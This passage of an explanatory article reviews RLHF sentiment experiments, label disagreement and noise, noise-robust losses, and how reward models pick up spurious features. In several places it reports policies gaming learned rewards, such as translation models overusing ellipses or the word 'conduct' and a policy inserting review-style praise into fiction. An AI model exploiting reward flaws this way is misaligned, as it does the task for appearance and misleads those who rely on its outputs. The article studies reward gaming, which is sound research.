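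The researchers also tested whether labels should come from the policy's own writing. A reward model that has only seen the untrained model's text may score the policy's text badly, because the policy gradually starts to write differently. In the alternative set-up, labelers kept judging new text as the policy changed. Before the policy wrote its nth continuation, the number of labels had to reach

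l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

where N₀ is the number of labels at the start and N the final total. Halfway through training, 75% of the additional labels were due. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times along the way, each time starting again from the original language model.

This extra work did not improve the results for sentiment, as the 50–50 result shows. This is probably because the untrained model already writes some sentences in which people smile or thank each other, and labels on those sentences provide most of the information needed to train a policy that writes happier text, at least at 10 nats and over a single sentence.

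Collecting labels during training also made the project much harder to run. OpenAI reports that labels typically had to come back within about 30 minutes, which left little time to check them. By the time Scale identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. For future work, the researchers recommended a compromise in which they would collect a batch of labels, train the policy, then collect another batch on the new policy's text.

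### A review classifier in place of people

The simulated version of the experiment used the log odds from the Amazon review classifier as the true reward. A program replaced the human labeler and always chose the continuation with the highest log odds. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train a 124-million-parameter policy, with a target KL divergence of 8 nats. They compared this policy with one trained directly on the classifier's score.

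Training needed 20,000 to 60,000 simulated comparisons to do nearly as well as direct access. That is far more than the 5,000 human labels, even though the simulated labeler never made a mistake. The simulated test was stricter, because the policy had to match a precise numerical score, including any quirks of the classifier, while people in the human test only judged which text was happier. Two policies could differ noticeably in log odds and still seem equally cheerful to a reader. The simulated experiment also used a much smaller language model, so its reward model may have learned more slowly.

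Knowing the true reward also let the researchers estimate the best possible policy for a given β:

π_opt(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

The formula multiplies each continuation's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose the only possible continuations are a gloomy one with a probability of 0.9 and a reward of 0, and a cheerful one with a probability of 0.1 and a reward of 4. If β is 2, the gloomy continuation's weight stays at 0.9 and the cheerful one's becomes 0.1 × e², or about 0.74. The weights add up to 1.64, so the cheerful continuation's probability rises to 0.74/1.64, or about 45%.

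After 2 million continuations, the trained policies still fell well short of this optimum, although longer training closed most of the gap. So policy training partly limited the results, and more labels would not have fixed that.

### Why the policy trained on human comparisons won

Labelers preferred the policy trained on human comparisons to the one trained on the review classifier for 77% of excerpts. Ziegler and colleagues didn't test why, but their samples strongly suggest it was because the classifier-trained policy put sentences from customer reviews into fiction. In the scene with Gunnar and Ailia, it wrote, "I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." After an excerpt that promises a story about a local politician, it called the story great in one sample and told the reader to read it again in another.

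The classifier had learned to recognize positive reviews, which is a different task from picking the happiest continuation. A reader who writes that a horror novel kept her awake for a week is praising it, but a character who can't sleep for a week is miserable. A constable who waves his visitors in with a smile is pleasant without giving an opinion on anything. The surest way to get a high score from the classifier is to have someone in the scene praise something.

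The difference in subject matter probably hurt as well. The classifier was trained on product reviews, which contain little narrative prose, so its scores for dialogue and action are less reliable. It also had no equivalent of the rule about offensive text. Finally, it was a small six-layer network, whereas the reward model trained on the human labels was much larger and started from a language model trained on novels.

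With so many differences, we can't conclude from the 77% that comparisons are better than absolute labels. Testing that would require having the same people label continuations of the same novels as positive or negative, then training a reward model of the same size on those labels. Based on the samples, I suspect the mismatch in the question is the biggest factor.

### What the win rates leave open

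The people who judged the policies came from the same workforce that had supplied the labels. This favours the policy trained on their comparisons over the one trained on reviews, because the reward model would have learned any habit the labelers shared, such as a preference for smiles, and the judges would then have voted for text that matched it. Labelers chose the same continuation out of four only 38% of the time, but they could still have shared a habit that affected some of their choices. Judges who had no part in the training would have helped to show whether shared habits affected the result.

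The labelers also judged only mood, so the 88% win rate is good evidence that the text became happier but weak evidence that people would prefer to read it. Each question covered one sentence following one excerpt, so labelers had no reason to penalize the model for repeating the same cheerful details, such as a smiling stranger, across samples.

Ziegler and colleagues left error bars off their human results because they had no estimate of how much policies vary between training runs, which they considered the largest source of uncertainty. One of their description policies, trained with 2,500 labels, did badly, which they attributed to randomness in reinforcement learning. Such variation is very unlikely to explain an 88–12 result, but it could easily hide a modest advantage for 20,000 labels or for labels collected during training.

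### Summarisation: 60,000 labels and a shortcut

The same method worked less well on summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. With 60,000 labels, the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the posts. Copying kept the summaries accurate for 29 of the 30 news articles and 26 of the 30 posts that the researchers checked. But OpenAI says the researchers themselves thought the human summaries captured the overall message better, and it suspects that labelers worked quickly by choosing whatever had been copied. Judging a summary requires reading the article, so a hurried labeler has a much stronger reason to look for a shortcut than when judging whether a sentence is happy. Collecting labels during training did help on this task, and the resulting summaries won about two-thirds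 of comparisons against those produced with the same number of labels collected beforehand.

### Later versions of the sentiment task

The closest replication is Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which rewrote OpenAI's code in a newer programming framework and got nearly identical learning curves for both style tasks. The replication used similar book data because part of the original dataset had been lost or corrupted. It compared learning curves rather than human judgements, so it confirms that the training procedure is reproducible but doesn't test the 88% figure.

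They also found that a very small technical choice could disrupt training. Adam, the algorithm that sets the size of each update, divides the update by a running measure of recent slopes plus a tiny constant. The old and new frameworks handle this constant differently, and the new one made larger updates early in training. With a model about twice the size of OpenAI's, one sentiment run reached a KL divergence of 17.5 nats, although the target was 6. This makes the missing error bars in the original paper harder to dismiss.

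Most other versions of the experiment replaced the novels with film reviews and the labelers with a film-review classifier, which rewards GPT-2 for writing positive reviews. The policy now writes the kind of text the classifier was trained on, which removes the mismatch that hurt OpenAI's review classifier. Hugging Face's *gpt2-imdb-pos*, a small downloadable model, used only 25,600 training texts and no human comparisons.

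*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) used this set-up to vary the number of absolute labels. GPT-2 had to continue film reviews positively even if the opening was negative. PPO raised its average sentiment score from 0.489 to 0.602. With a reward classifier trained on a tenth of the labels, the policy still reached 0.598, as measured by the classifier trained on all of them. Training the model only to imitate reviews reached 0.539. Crowdworkers who had not supplied the reward labels also rated the reinforcement-learning methods above imitation on this task. Their ratings are a useful outside check, although the text and the question differed from OpenAI's.

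*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO and tested it on film reviews. Preferences between pairs of continuations again came from a classifier instead of a human. Across 22 training runs, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO was given the classifier's true score. In that case, PPO's shortfall must have come from the optimisation, not from errors in the reward. This fits the gap that Ziegler and colleagues found between their policies and the estimated optimum.

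The direction of the change may matter too. In a hobby project by the blogger djdumpling (2025), GPT-2's continuations of an opening about a film scored about 0.8 out of 1 for positivity before training, and teaching the model to write negative reviews took longer.

The method has worked less well on other kinds of text. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, Gwern adapted OpenAI's code to folk tunes and poems between November 2019 and January 2020. At first, every tune received a reward of −1 because the code penalised text without a full stop, which the music notation rarely contains. Even after Gwern removed that rule and collected about 7,400 ratings, the trained model's samples won only 93 of 210 blind comparisons. Gwern suspected that there were too few ratings and found the reward model easy to fool. The tunes also ran to 256 tokens, more than ten times the length of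 OpenAI's continuations, and a good tune depends on how its parts fit together, whereas mentioning a smile can be enough to make a sentence happy.

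## Label quality: disagreement, error and bias in the labels

### How often people agree

People often disagree about which of four text continuations is the happiest. Ziegler and colleagues estimated how often two people picked the same continuation, using 100 questions that five paid labelers and two of the researchers had all answered. They did the same for summaries of Reddit posts.

| Who is compared | Happiest continuation | Best summary |
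|---|---|---|
| Random picks | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

(The main text of the paper gives the agreement between researchers and labelers as 38% for sentiment and 46% for summaries. Those are the figures for two labelers in the appendix, so the main text probably quotes the wrong row.)

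Some of the disagreement arose because the same model wrote all four continuations of each excerpt, so the best two were often nearly tied. Even the researchers who set the task disagreed with each other on 38% of the questions.

People also disagree when they label chatbot responses. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labelers. The labelers chose between two responses, so random picks would agree half the time. The 63% is about a quarter of the way from chance to full agreement, as is the 44% agreement between a researcher and a labeler judging happiness. By this measure, people found it about as hard to agree on mood as on the general quality of a chatbot's answer.

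The table also helps distinguish carelessness from a difference in standards. Suppose each question has one best continuation, and a person picks it with probability q and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Two people with the same q then agree with probability q² + (1−q)²/3. For sentiment, the observed agreement implies a q of 56% for labelers and 78% for researchers. Under this model, a researcher and a labeler should agree 47% of the time, which is close to the measured 44%. The labelers therefore seem to have applied roughly the same standard as the researchers, but less reliably.

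For summaries, the same calculation predicts that a researcher and a labeler would agree a little over half the time, but they agreed only 38% of the time. The labelers agreed more with each other than with the researchers, so they probably shared a standard that the researchers didn't. This fits the suspicion that the labelers were rewarding copied sentences. The calculation is crude, because some questions are harder than others, but the contrast between the two tasks is large.

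### Screening the labelers

Scale AI screened the labelers with hidden test questions. It first taught the task to a few trusted people and had them answer a large number of questions. Scale took the questions on which several of them agreed and mixed these benchmarks in with the real questions it gave to freelancers. It kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability and removed those who did badly.

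The researchers replaced their early 1-to-10 ratings with a choice among four options, partly because screening is easier when an answer either matches the benchmark or doesn't.

Benchmark questions have two weaknesses. Their text came from the untrained model, so when the researchers collected labels during training, freelancers could more and more easily tell it apart from the policy's newer text. The questions were also easier than average, because Scale kept only those on which its trusted labelers agreed. They can catch people who click at random, but they're a poor test of how carefully people handle close choices.

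### Random flips

How much damage a wrong label does depends on how the errors arise. The mildest case is a random flip, such as a slip of the mouse, which is equally likely for any pair of texts. Suppose careful judges prefer text A to text B with probability p, and flips reverse a share e of all labels. A then wins the label either when the judge prefers A and no flip occurs, or when the judge prefers B and a flip occurs:

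p′ = p(1−e) + (1−p)e = (1−2e)p + e

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, p′ is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74, and the log odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds are the difference between the two scores, so A's lead shrinks by about half. A still scores higher, because p′ stays above 0.5 whenever p is above 0.5 and e is below 0.5.

The shrinkage is uneven, and large differences suffer most:

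| True preference for A | True log odds | Log odds with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, A can't win more than 80% of them, however much happier it is, so its log odds of winning can't exceed 1.39. The flips also mean that log odds no longer add up as the Bradley-Terry model requires. If A leads B by 2.20 in log odds and B leads C by 2.20, A should lead C by 4.40. After the flips, the two smaller leads are 1.05 each, but A's lead over C is 1.34 instead of their sum, 2.10. No set of scores fits all three leads exactly, so the reward model can only approximate them.

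Shrinking all rewards by the same factor would affect the policy like a stronger KL penalty. Normalising the rewards to a variance of 1, as Ziegler and colleagues did, reverses this uniform shrinkage but doesn't restore the spacing at the top of the scale.

The main drawback of random flips is that developers need more labels. For a close pair, flipping 20% of the labels shrinks the distance between p and one half to 60% of its original size. The uncertainty of an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller difference takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many. By this estimate, 5,000 labels with 20% flipped are about as informative as 1,800 clean ones.

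### Errors on close calls

Real labeling errors are rarely spread evenly. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that people are more likely to mislabel similar responses than clearly different ones.

Suppose labelers get 2% of the obvious pairs wrong and 40% of the close ones. An obvious pair with p = 0.95 falls to 0.93, which lowers its log odds from 2.94 to 2.62. A close pair with p = 0.60 falls to 0.52, which lowers its log odds from 0.41 to 0.08. The same item in each pair is still preferred, but a reward model trained on a limited number of labels will learn very little about degrees of happiness beyond obvious differences, such as that between a wedding and a funeral.

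How much this matters depends on what is at stake in the close calls. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, study the regret, meaning the true reward lost by picking the response with the highest learned score instead of the best one. They prove that the regret is at most a constant times

(squared error of the learned scores)^(1/(3−2α))

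where α lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the best response is rarely in a near tie. With a squared error of 0.001, the power comes to 0.1 if α is close to 0, 0.03 if α is 0.5, and 0.001 if α is close to 1. These are upper limits with an unknown constant in front, so they illustrate how the guarantee improves and don't predict actual losses. The intuition is simple: when one continuation is far happier than the rest, a somewhat inaccurate score still picks it.

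Showing labelers only continuations with clearly different moods would give cleaner labels, but the reward model would then be trained on few comparisons between cheerful texts, which are mostly what a trained policy writes.

### Systematic bias

A shared habit does more harm than either kind of noise, because it can reverse the order of two texts. Suppose A ends with an old man quietly content at his window and B with a stranger who smiles. Careful judges prefer A 60% of the time. But on 30% of the questions, labelers are in a hurry and pick whichever continuation contains a smile. The share of labels that A wins is then

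0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.42

The log odds change from +0.41 to −0.32, so the reward model learns that B is happier.

Collecting more labels makes this worse in one respect. With 100 labels for this pair, the observed share would be 42% give or take 5 points, so it might by chance come out on the right side of one half. With 10,000 labels it would be 42% give or take half a point, and the reward model would be wrong with great confidence. Extra labels reduce random error only. Hidden test questions may not help either, because the continuation with a smile often really is the happiest, and a worker who uses the shortcut could pass most of them. (A reward model can also pick up such a habit from correct labels, but that is a separate problem.)

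Ziegler and colleagues suggest changing the question for ambiguous tasks. For summaries, labelers would describe a problem with the text or correct it, rather than choose the best text. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that each has found a real one. The change would probably also help with hurried labelers, since describing a problem requires reading the text.

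### How much damage noisy labels do in practice

Researchers usually study label noise by deliberately adding errors to a dataset. Afsharrad and colleagues randomized some of the labels in HelpSteer2, which compares chatbot responses on a seven-point scale. They then trained their ordinal reward model on this data and tested it on two benchmarks with unaltered labels.

| Labels replaced at random | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
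|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The reward model was thus still quite useful after half its labels had been replaced with random ones. However, a random label often favours the better response. Three of the seven grades favour each response and one is a tie, so a random grade reverses the preference only 43% of the time. Replacing half the labels therefore reverses about 21% of the preferences, and replacing a quarter reverses about 11%.

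Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic shift noise, which moves a label one grade up or down with equal probability. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when every label had moved. Despite its name, this noise has little to do with systematic bias, because the shifts cancel out on average. A one-grade shift also can't reverse a preference, though it can turn a slight one into a tie. The results do suggest how much accuracy varies by chance. The model with every label shifted scored 3.8 points higher than the one with three quarters shifted, so the 3.9-point loss from 25% random labels may be partly due to chance.

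Nishimori and colleagues found that flipped labels did much more damage in one experiment than in another. In the first, they trained a reward model on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits to give the larger digit a higher score. With the usual Bradley-Terry loss, the model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 73.9% when 20% of the labels were flipped, and to 58.3% when 40% were flipped. In the second, they used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 chatbot comparisons, and GPT-4o-mini judged its responses against reference responses. On comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, flipping 40% of the labels reduced the win rate only from 84.5% to 79.6%.

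The results are easier to compare where a similar share of preferences is reversed:

| Experiment | Preferences reversed | What was measured | Clean labels | Damaged labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afsharrad and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | About 21% | Reward model's accuracy on RewardBench | 84.3% | 75.7% |
| Nishimori and colleagues, digits | 20% | Reward model's accuracy | 89.8% | 73.9% |
| Nishimori and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 20% | Policy's win rate | 84.5% | 81.8% |
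| Nishimori and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 20% | Policy's win rate | 60.3% | 58.3% |

The reward models lost 9 to 16 points while the policies lost only 2 or 3, partly because the two numbers measure different things. Accuracy counts every pair the reward model gets wrong, however close, while a policy can improve as long as training pushes it in the right direction on average. The researchers had also first trained the policies to imitate the chosen responses, so some of the 84.5% win rate would have been there without any training on comparisons.

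Training time probably matters too. The digit network went through its labels a hundred times, so it had many chances to memorise the flipped ones. The reward models in the HelpSteer2 tests went through theirs five times, and the policies only once. Moderate random noise is therefore a fairly small problem for a short training run that starts from a good language model, but a serious one for a network that sees the same few labels many times.

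### Loss functions that tolerate flips

The Bradley-Terry loss is sensitive to flipped labels because it grows without limit as the reward model scores the chosen text further below the rejected text. The loss is 3.05 when the chosen text trails by 3 points and about 10 when it trails by 10. A few flipped labels on obvious pairs can therefore strongly influence training.

Nishimori and colleagues use symmetric losses instead. Let z be the chosen text's lead. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is always the same constant K. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), for which K is 1. A lead of 3 gives a loss of 0.05, and a deficit of 3 gives 0.95. With a share e of flipped labels, the expected loss is

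(1−e)ℓ(z) + eℓ(−z) = (1−e)ℓ(z) + e(K − ℓ(z)) = (1−2e)ℓ(z) + eK

Label flips multiply the loss by a constant and add another constant, and neither changes which scores minimise it. With unlimited data, a reward model trained on flipped labels would therefore learn the same ranking as one trained on clean labels.

With limited data, the advantage is real but incomplete. On the digits, accuracy with the sigmoid loss fell from 91.2% to 85.6% at 20% flips, a third of the drop with the usual loss. At 40% flips it was 68.8%. For the policies trained on HH-RLHF, the sigmoid version won 84.4% of comparisons at 20% flips, against 81.8% for ordinary DPO. (KTO's loss follows the same S-shaped curve.)

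Symmetric losses have this robustness, but they recover the order of the texts and not how far apart their rewards are. Those distances affect a policy trained with a KL penalty.

The proof also assumes that the chance of an error doesn't depend on the texts. It can cover a labeler who favours whichever text appears first, provided the order is random. Nishimori and colleagues give another example, a labeler who always favours GPT-4's responses over an older model's. But if GPT-4's writing is recognisable, the reward model can learn the same bias, and a symmetric loss won't remove it.

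### Finding the wrong labels

Researchers can also try to find bad labels and correct or remove them. In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For about a quarter of the pairs, the rejected response had a higher average score across the ten models than the chosen one, even though the models had trained on those labels.

Some of these labels look plainly wrong. In one pair, the prompt asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the labeler chose the response "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice. On the held-out data, GPT-4 agreed with only 16% of the labels among the 500 pairs with the most negative averages, compared with 54% where the average was near zero and 96% where it was highest.

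The researchers then split the training data into tenths by average score difference and trained a reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, but reversing the labels in those tenths made the data useful for training. Models trained on the next two tenths learned almost nothing. The top tenth didn't produce the best model, apparently because the model learned superficial patterns from such easy cases.

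Wang and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which trains the reward model as if each label had a small chance α of being wrong:

loss = −(1−α) ln p − α ln(1−p)

Here p is the predicted probability of the recorded choice. The loss is lowest when p equals 1−α, so with an α of 0.1, widening the score difference beyond 2.20 increases the loss. This limits how closely the reward model fits any single label, whether the label is right or wrong.

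After the researchers reversed the most suspicious 10% of labels, the resulting policy won 66% of harmlessness comparisons against the policy trained on the original labels and lost 10%. But they trained all these policies without a KL penalty, so the policies could exploit errors in the reward model more than usual. The benefit would probably be smaller in an ordinary run.

The ten models' votes can't reveal a bias that runs through the whole dataset. If most labelers favour smiles, all ten models will too. The careful minority's labels will then look wrong, and reversing them would strengthen the bias.

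### Estimates of noise in public datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the label noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that a classifier confidently contradicts.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
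| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The two highest figures can't be rates of random flips. If 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF had been flipped at random, no reward model could predict more than 61% of held-back labels from the same source, but Wang and colleagues' models predicted more than 65%. A more likely explanation is that Pan and colleagues work with absolute labels, while HH-RLHF consists of comparisons. Their count for this dataset, 321,600, is twice its number of training comparisons, so they apparently labelled each chosen response as good and each rejected one as bad. A chosen response can still be poor, and a classifier that evaluates it alone will often contradict its label. If so, the flags measure how badly comparisons translate into absolute labels more than how often people made mistakes.

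Pan and colleagues developed a filter for training on noisy labels. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two sets of items with the least total mismatch. The filter matches the label of one text with the predicted score of another, and the mismatch is small if the texts are similar and the score fits the label. It matches only part of the data, for example 80% if Cleanlab suggests that 20% of labels are wrong, and leaves out the worst matches. A glowing review marked negative among many similar reviews marked positive would match poorly, so it would be left out of training.

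The researchers flipped 20% of the labels in three datasets and tested on clean ones. On PKU-SafeRLHF, their filter reduced the mean squared error from 0.089 to 0.057, but the best older method reached 0.062. The gains for policies were smaller. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained against the filtered reward model gave safe responses to 74.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, compared with 72.7% without the filter. Policy training lasted only 20 steps, so errors in the reward model had little time to affect the policy.

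The filter relies on similar texts having similar labels. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if errors form a consistent pattern, as they do when labelers share a bias. The filter may also treat the correct negative label on a sarcastic review as an error, because the review resembles sincere praise.

### Errors in sentiment datasets

Many sentiment datasets don't record how a reader judged the text. The widely used IMDB dataset takes its labels from the reviewer's own star rating. It labels reviews with seven or more stars out of ten as positive and those with four or fewer as negative, and leaves out the rest. A reviewer who gives seven stars may still spend most of the review complaining about the ending, and a reader who sees only the text would reasonably call it negative.

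Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used the program Cleanlab to flag suspicious labels in the IMDB test set and asked crowdworkers to check them. They estimated that about 2.9% of the IMDB labels (725 of 25,000) and about 3.9% of the Amazon review labels were wrong. The true rates may be higher, because the crowdworkers checked only labels that Cleanlab had flagged.

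An error rate of 3% hardly affects a classifier's accuracy, but it matters if the log odds serve as a reward. If the IMDB errors were random flips, even the most enthusiastic review would have a 2.9% chance of a negative label. Its correct log odds would be about 3.5, so a score of +8 would be too high. If the errors occur mostly in mixed and sarcastic reviews, the correct log odds for a plainly enthusiastic review could be higher. The second case seems more likely, given where the labels come from, but the overall error rate isn't enough to confirm it.

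Alipour and colleagues (2026), cited by Afsharrad and colleagues, found that even experienced content moderators often disagreed about the same material. The label for a sarcastic comment depends on whether the reader recognizes the sarcasm. The label for a mixed review depends on how much weight the reader gives each part, so two careful people can label it differently without either making a mistake.

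Neutral text causes a different problem, because many datasets leave it out. The full Stanford Sentiment Treebank has 11,855 sentences, and its two-class version drops about 2,200 neutral ones. Radford and colleagues reported 91.8% accuracy on the two-class version, which excludes the sentences that are hardest to call positive or negative. Such sentences are common in fiction. For example, a classifier trained only on positive and negative examples still has to score a sentence in which a constable asks his visitors what they want, but none of its training labels show what that score should be.

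## What the reward model learns from sentiment labels

A reward model can learn the wrong thing even when every label is right. Happy texts differ from unhappy ones in many ways besides mood. For example, they tend to mention weddings more and hospitals less, and to use more exclamation marks. A label records whether people found a text happy, but not which features led them to that judgment. Researchers call a feature spurious if it correlates with the labels but isn't what people meant to judge.

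### A training set full of exclamation marks

Suppose every happy text in a training set contains an exclamation mark and no unhappy text does. A very simple reward model could score each text as

s = aH + bE

H stands for mood and is +1 for a happy text and −1 for an unhappy one. E is +2 if the text has an exclamation mark and −2 if it doesn't. E has larger values because we assume that the pretrained network represents punctuation more strongly than mood. Training sets the weights a and b.

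Because E is always twice H in this training set, every happy text scores a + 2b. The model responds only to mood if a = 3 and b = 0, and only to the exclamation mark if a = 0 and b = 1.5. Both versions give every happy text a score of 3 and have the same loss, so the labels give no basis for choosing between them.

Training settles somewhere in between. If both weights start at zero, each update changes b twice as much as a, because E is twice as large. By the time happy texts score 3, a is 0.6 and b is 1.2. The model then scores new texts like this:

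| Text | From mood | From punctuation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We won the cup!" | +0.6 | +2.4 | +3.0 |
| "They towed my car again!" | −0.6 | +2.4 | +1.8 |
| "She was glad to be home." | +0.6 | −2.4 | −1.8 |
| "The clinic has closed." | −0.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |

The text about the towed car scores 3.6 points higher than the one about the happy homecoming. Testing the model on held-out labels from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem, because the happy texts there also all have exclamation marks, so the model would get every one right. Having people compare pairs of texts wouldn't help either if the happier text in each pair always had the exclamation mark.

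Exceptions help, but slowly. Suppose the developers continue training on 980 ordinary texts and 20 exceptions, such as the homecoming. Each exception has a slope of about 0.86, while each ordinary text, which the model already fits well, has a slope of only 0.05. But together the ordinary texts outweigh the exceptions by about 46 to 17, so b keeps growing. b starts to fall only once the ordinary texts score about 4. A run that uses each label only once, as in the 2019 experiment, could easily stop before the exceptions have had much effect.

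### Spurious features in learned rewards

Something very similar happened with ellipses ("...") in machine translation. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, trained a network on Chinese-to-English translations in which experts had marked the errors. The experts had found nothing wrong with 98.3% of the ellipses, probably because translators rarely use one in the wrong place. The network learned to give ellipses almost the full reward wherever they appeared. When Pang and colleagues trained a translation model on this reward, more than three quarters of its translations contained an ellipsis.

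In another run, the favoured word was "conduct". It made up 0.01% of the tokens in the labelled data, but about 95% of its uses were free of errors. The translation model began to write that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence". On BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, the models trained on the learned reward scored at most 21.0, down from 23.1 before this training.

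Pang and colleagues also built three artificial cases from Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. In each, they trained a reward model to tell valid grids from invalid ones.

| Flaw in the training data | Accuracy on held-back grids | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1 million grids were invalid but labelled valid, and only these ended in 7 | 99.3% | The reward model accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7 |
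| 99.9% of invalid grids repeated a number in the last nine cells | 99.9% | Early in training, 92.8% of the policy's grids without such a repeat were still invalid |
| Every grid ended in 1 | 96.5% | The reward model accepted 659 of 1,000 invalid grids with other endings, but only 1 of 1,000 ending in 1 |

Only the first case involves label errors. The results show that accuracy on held-out labels, even above 99%, is no evidence that a reward model has learned the intended feature. They don't show how often a model learns the wrong feature in practice, because the networks were tiny and the data was designed to mislead them.

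### Sentiment as a direction inside a language model

The exclamation-mark example assumed that the network represents mood less strongly than punctuation. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) looked for a single direction that tracks sentiment in the activations of GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models. Activations are the lists of numbers that a network computes at each token. A direction is a set of weights, one for each number in the list. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a single number, which is also how a reward model's final layer works.

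The researchers put 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives into a film review template and recorded the activations at each adjective. A clustering algorithm split the activations into two groups without using labels, and the line between the groups' centres gave the direction. Four other methods found similar directions. In GPT-2, negation changed the value along the direction. In "You never fail", the word "fail" is negative in the early layers and becomes positive a few layers later.

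To check that the model uses this direction, Tigges and colleagues paired positive and negative phrases from film reviews and swapped only the two phrases' values along it. With the best of the five methods, this reversed a Pythia model's prediction for 53.5% of the pairs, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. Removing the direction reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 76%. A model that started at 90% on a two-way choice, for example, would drop to about 60%.

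Nearly half of that loss came from removing the direction at commas. The model stores information about a clause's sentiment at tokens that have no sentiment of their own, such as commas, full stops and names. In the exclamation-mark example, the activations at the mark in "We won the cup!" may therefore represent the sentiment of the whole sentence, so a reward model that responds strongly at that position isn't necessarily responding to the punctuation. Testing this would require replacing the mark with a full stop and keeping the words the same.

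This direction formed without any sentiment labels, as did the sentiment unit that OpenAI found in 2017, so a reward model built from such a network starts with a usable feature for mood. However, the experiment involved no reward models, so it can't show that one trained on sentiment labels would use this direction rather than another feature.

More recent work suggests that the direction is only part of what distinguishes positive from negative text. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o describe 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, each with a good and a bad outcome. GPT-4o wrote every version in four manners (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference between the representations of good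 and bad versions pointed in nearly the same direction for new events as for the events used to find it. But this direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared difference between the two versions in individual pairs.

Some of the remainder reflected manner and audience. When the researchers used the part linked to manner to steer a Llama model's writing, judges who didn't know which text was steered found that it matched the target manner better in 92.8% of comparisons. The steered text kept the requested good or bad outcome 98.7% of the time. So a network can represent enthusiasm as partly separate from good news. If most of the happy texts in a training set are also enthusiastic, a reward model could learn either feature. If it learns enthusiasm, it might undervalue a restrained account of good news.

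### What a policy learns from a sentiment reward

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah et al., 2023) tried to recover the reward from inside policies trained to continue film reviews positively. The reward came from VADER rather than a learned model. VADER is a list of words, each scored with the average of ten human ratings from −4 to +4. A text's reward was the sum of its words' scores divided by five, with limits at −10 and +10. A text whose only rated words were "great" (3.1) and "loved" (2.9) would get a reward of 1.2.

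After training three small models on this reward, the researchers put positive, neutral and negative words into the same sentences and measured how far the activations moved from the neutral version, counting movement caused by negative words as negative. They trained a probe, a simple regression, to predict this signed distance from the activations, and compared its predictions with the VADER ratings.

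The probes mostly distinguished positive words from negative ones but recovered very little of VADER's ranking of them. Depending on the model, they gave the correct sign for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones. But Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.093, 0.042 and 0.023. Even the best probe put only about 55% of word pairs in the right order. One probe scored "precious" at −0.81, although VADER rates it at 2.7.

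These two results are hard to reconcile. If the words were an even mix of positive and negative, getting that many signs right should produce a tau of around 0.3. Perhaps nearly all the words in the ranking test had the same sign, or the two tests used different words. Marks and colleagues attribute the low correlations partly to unbalanced training data and the difficulty of the task. They also found that predictions were worse for words the policy rarely wrote, which makes sense, since a policy can only learn the reward for words it tries.

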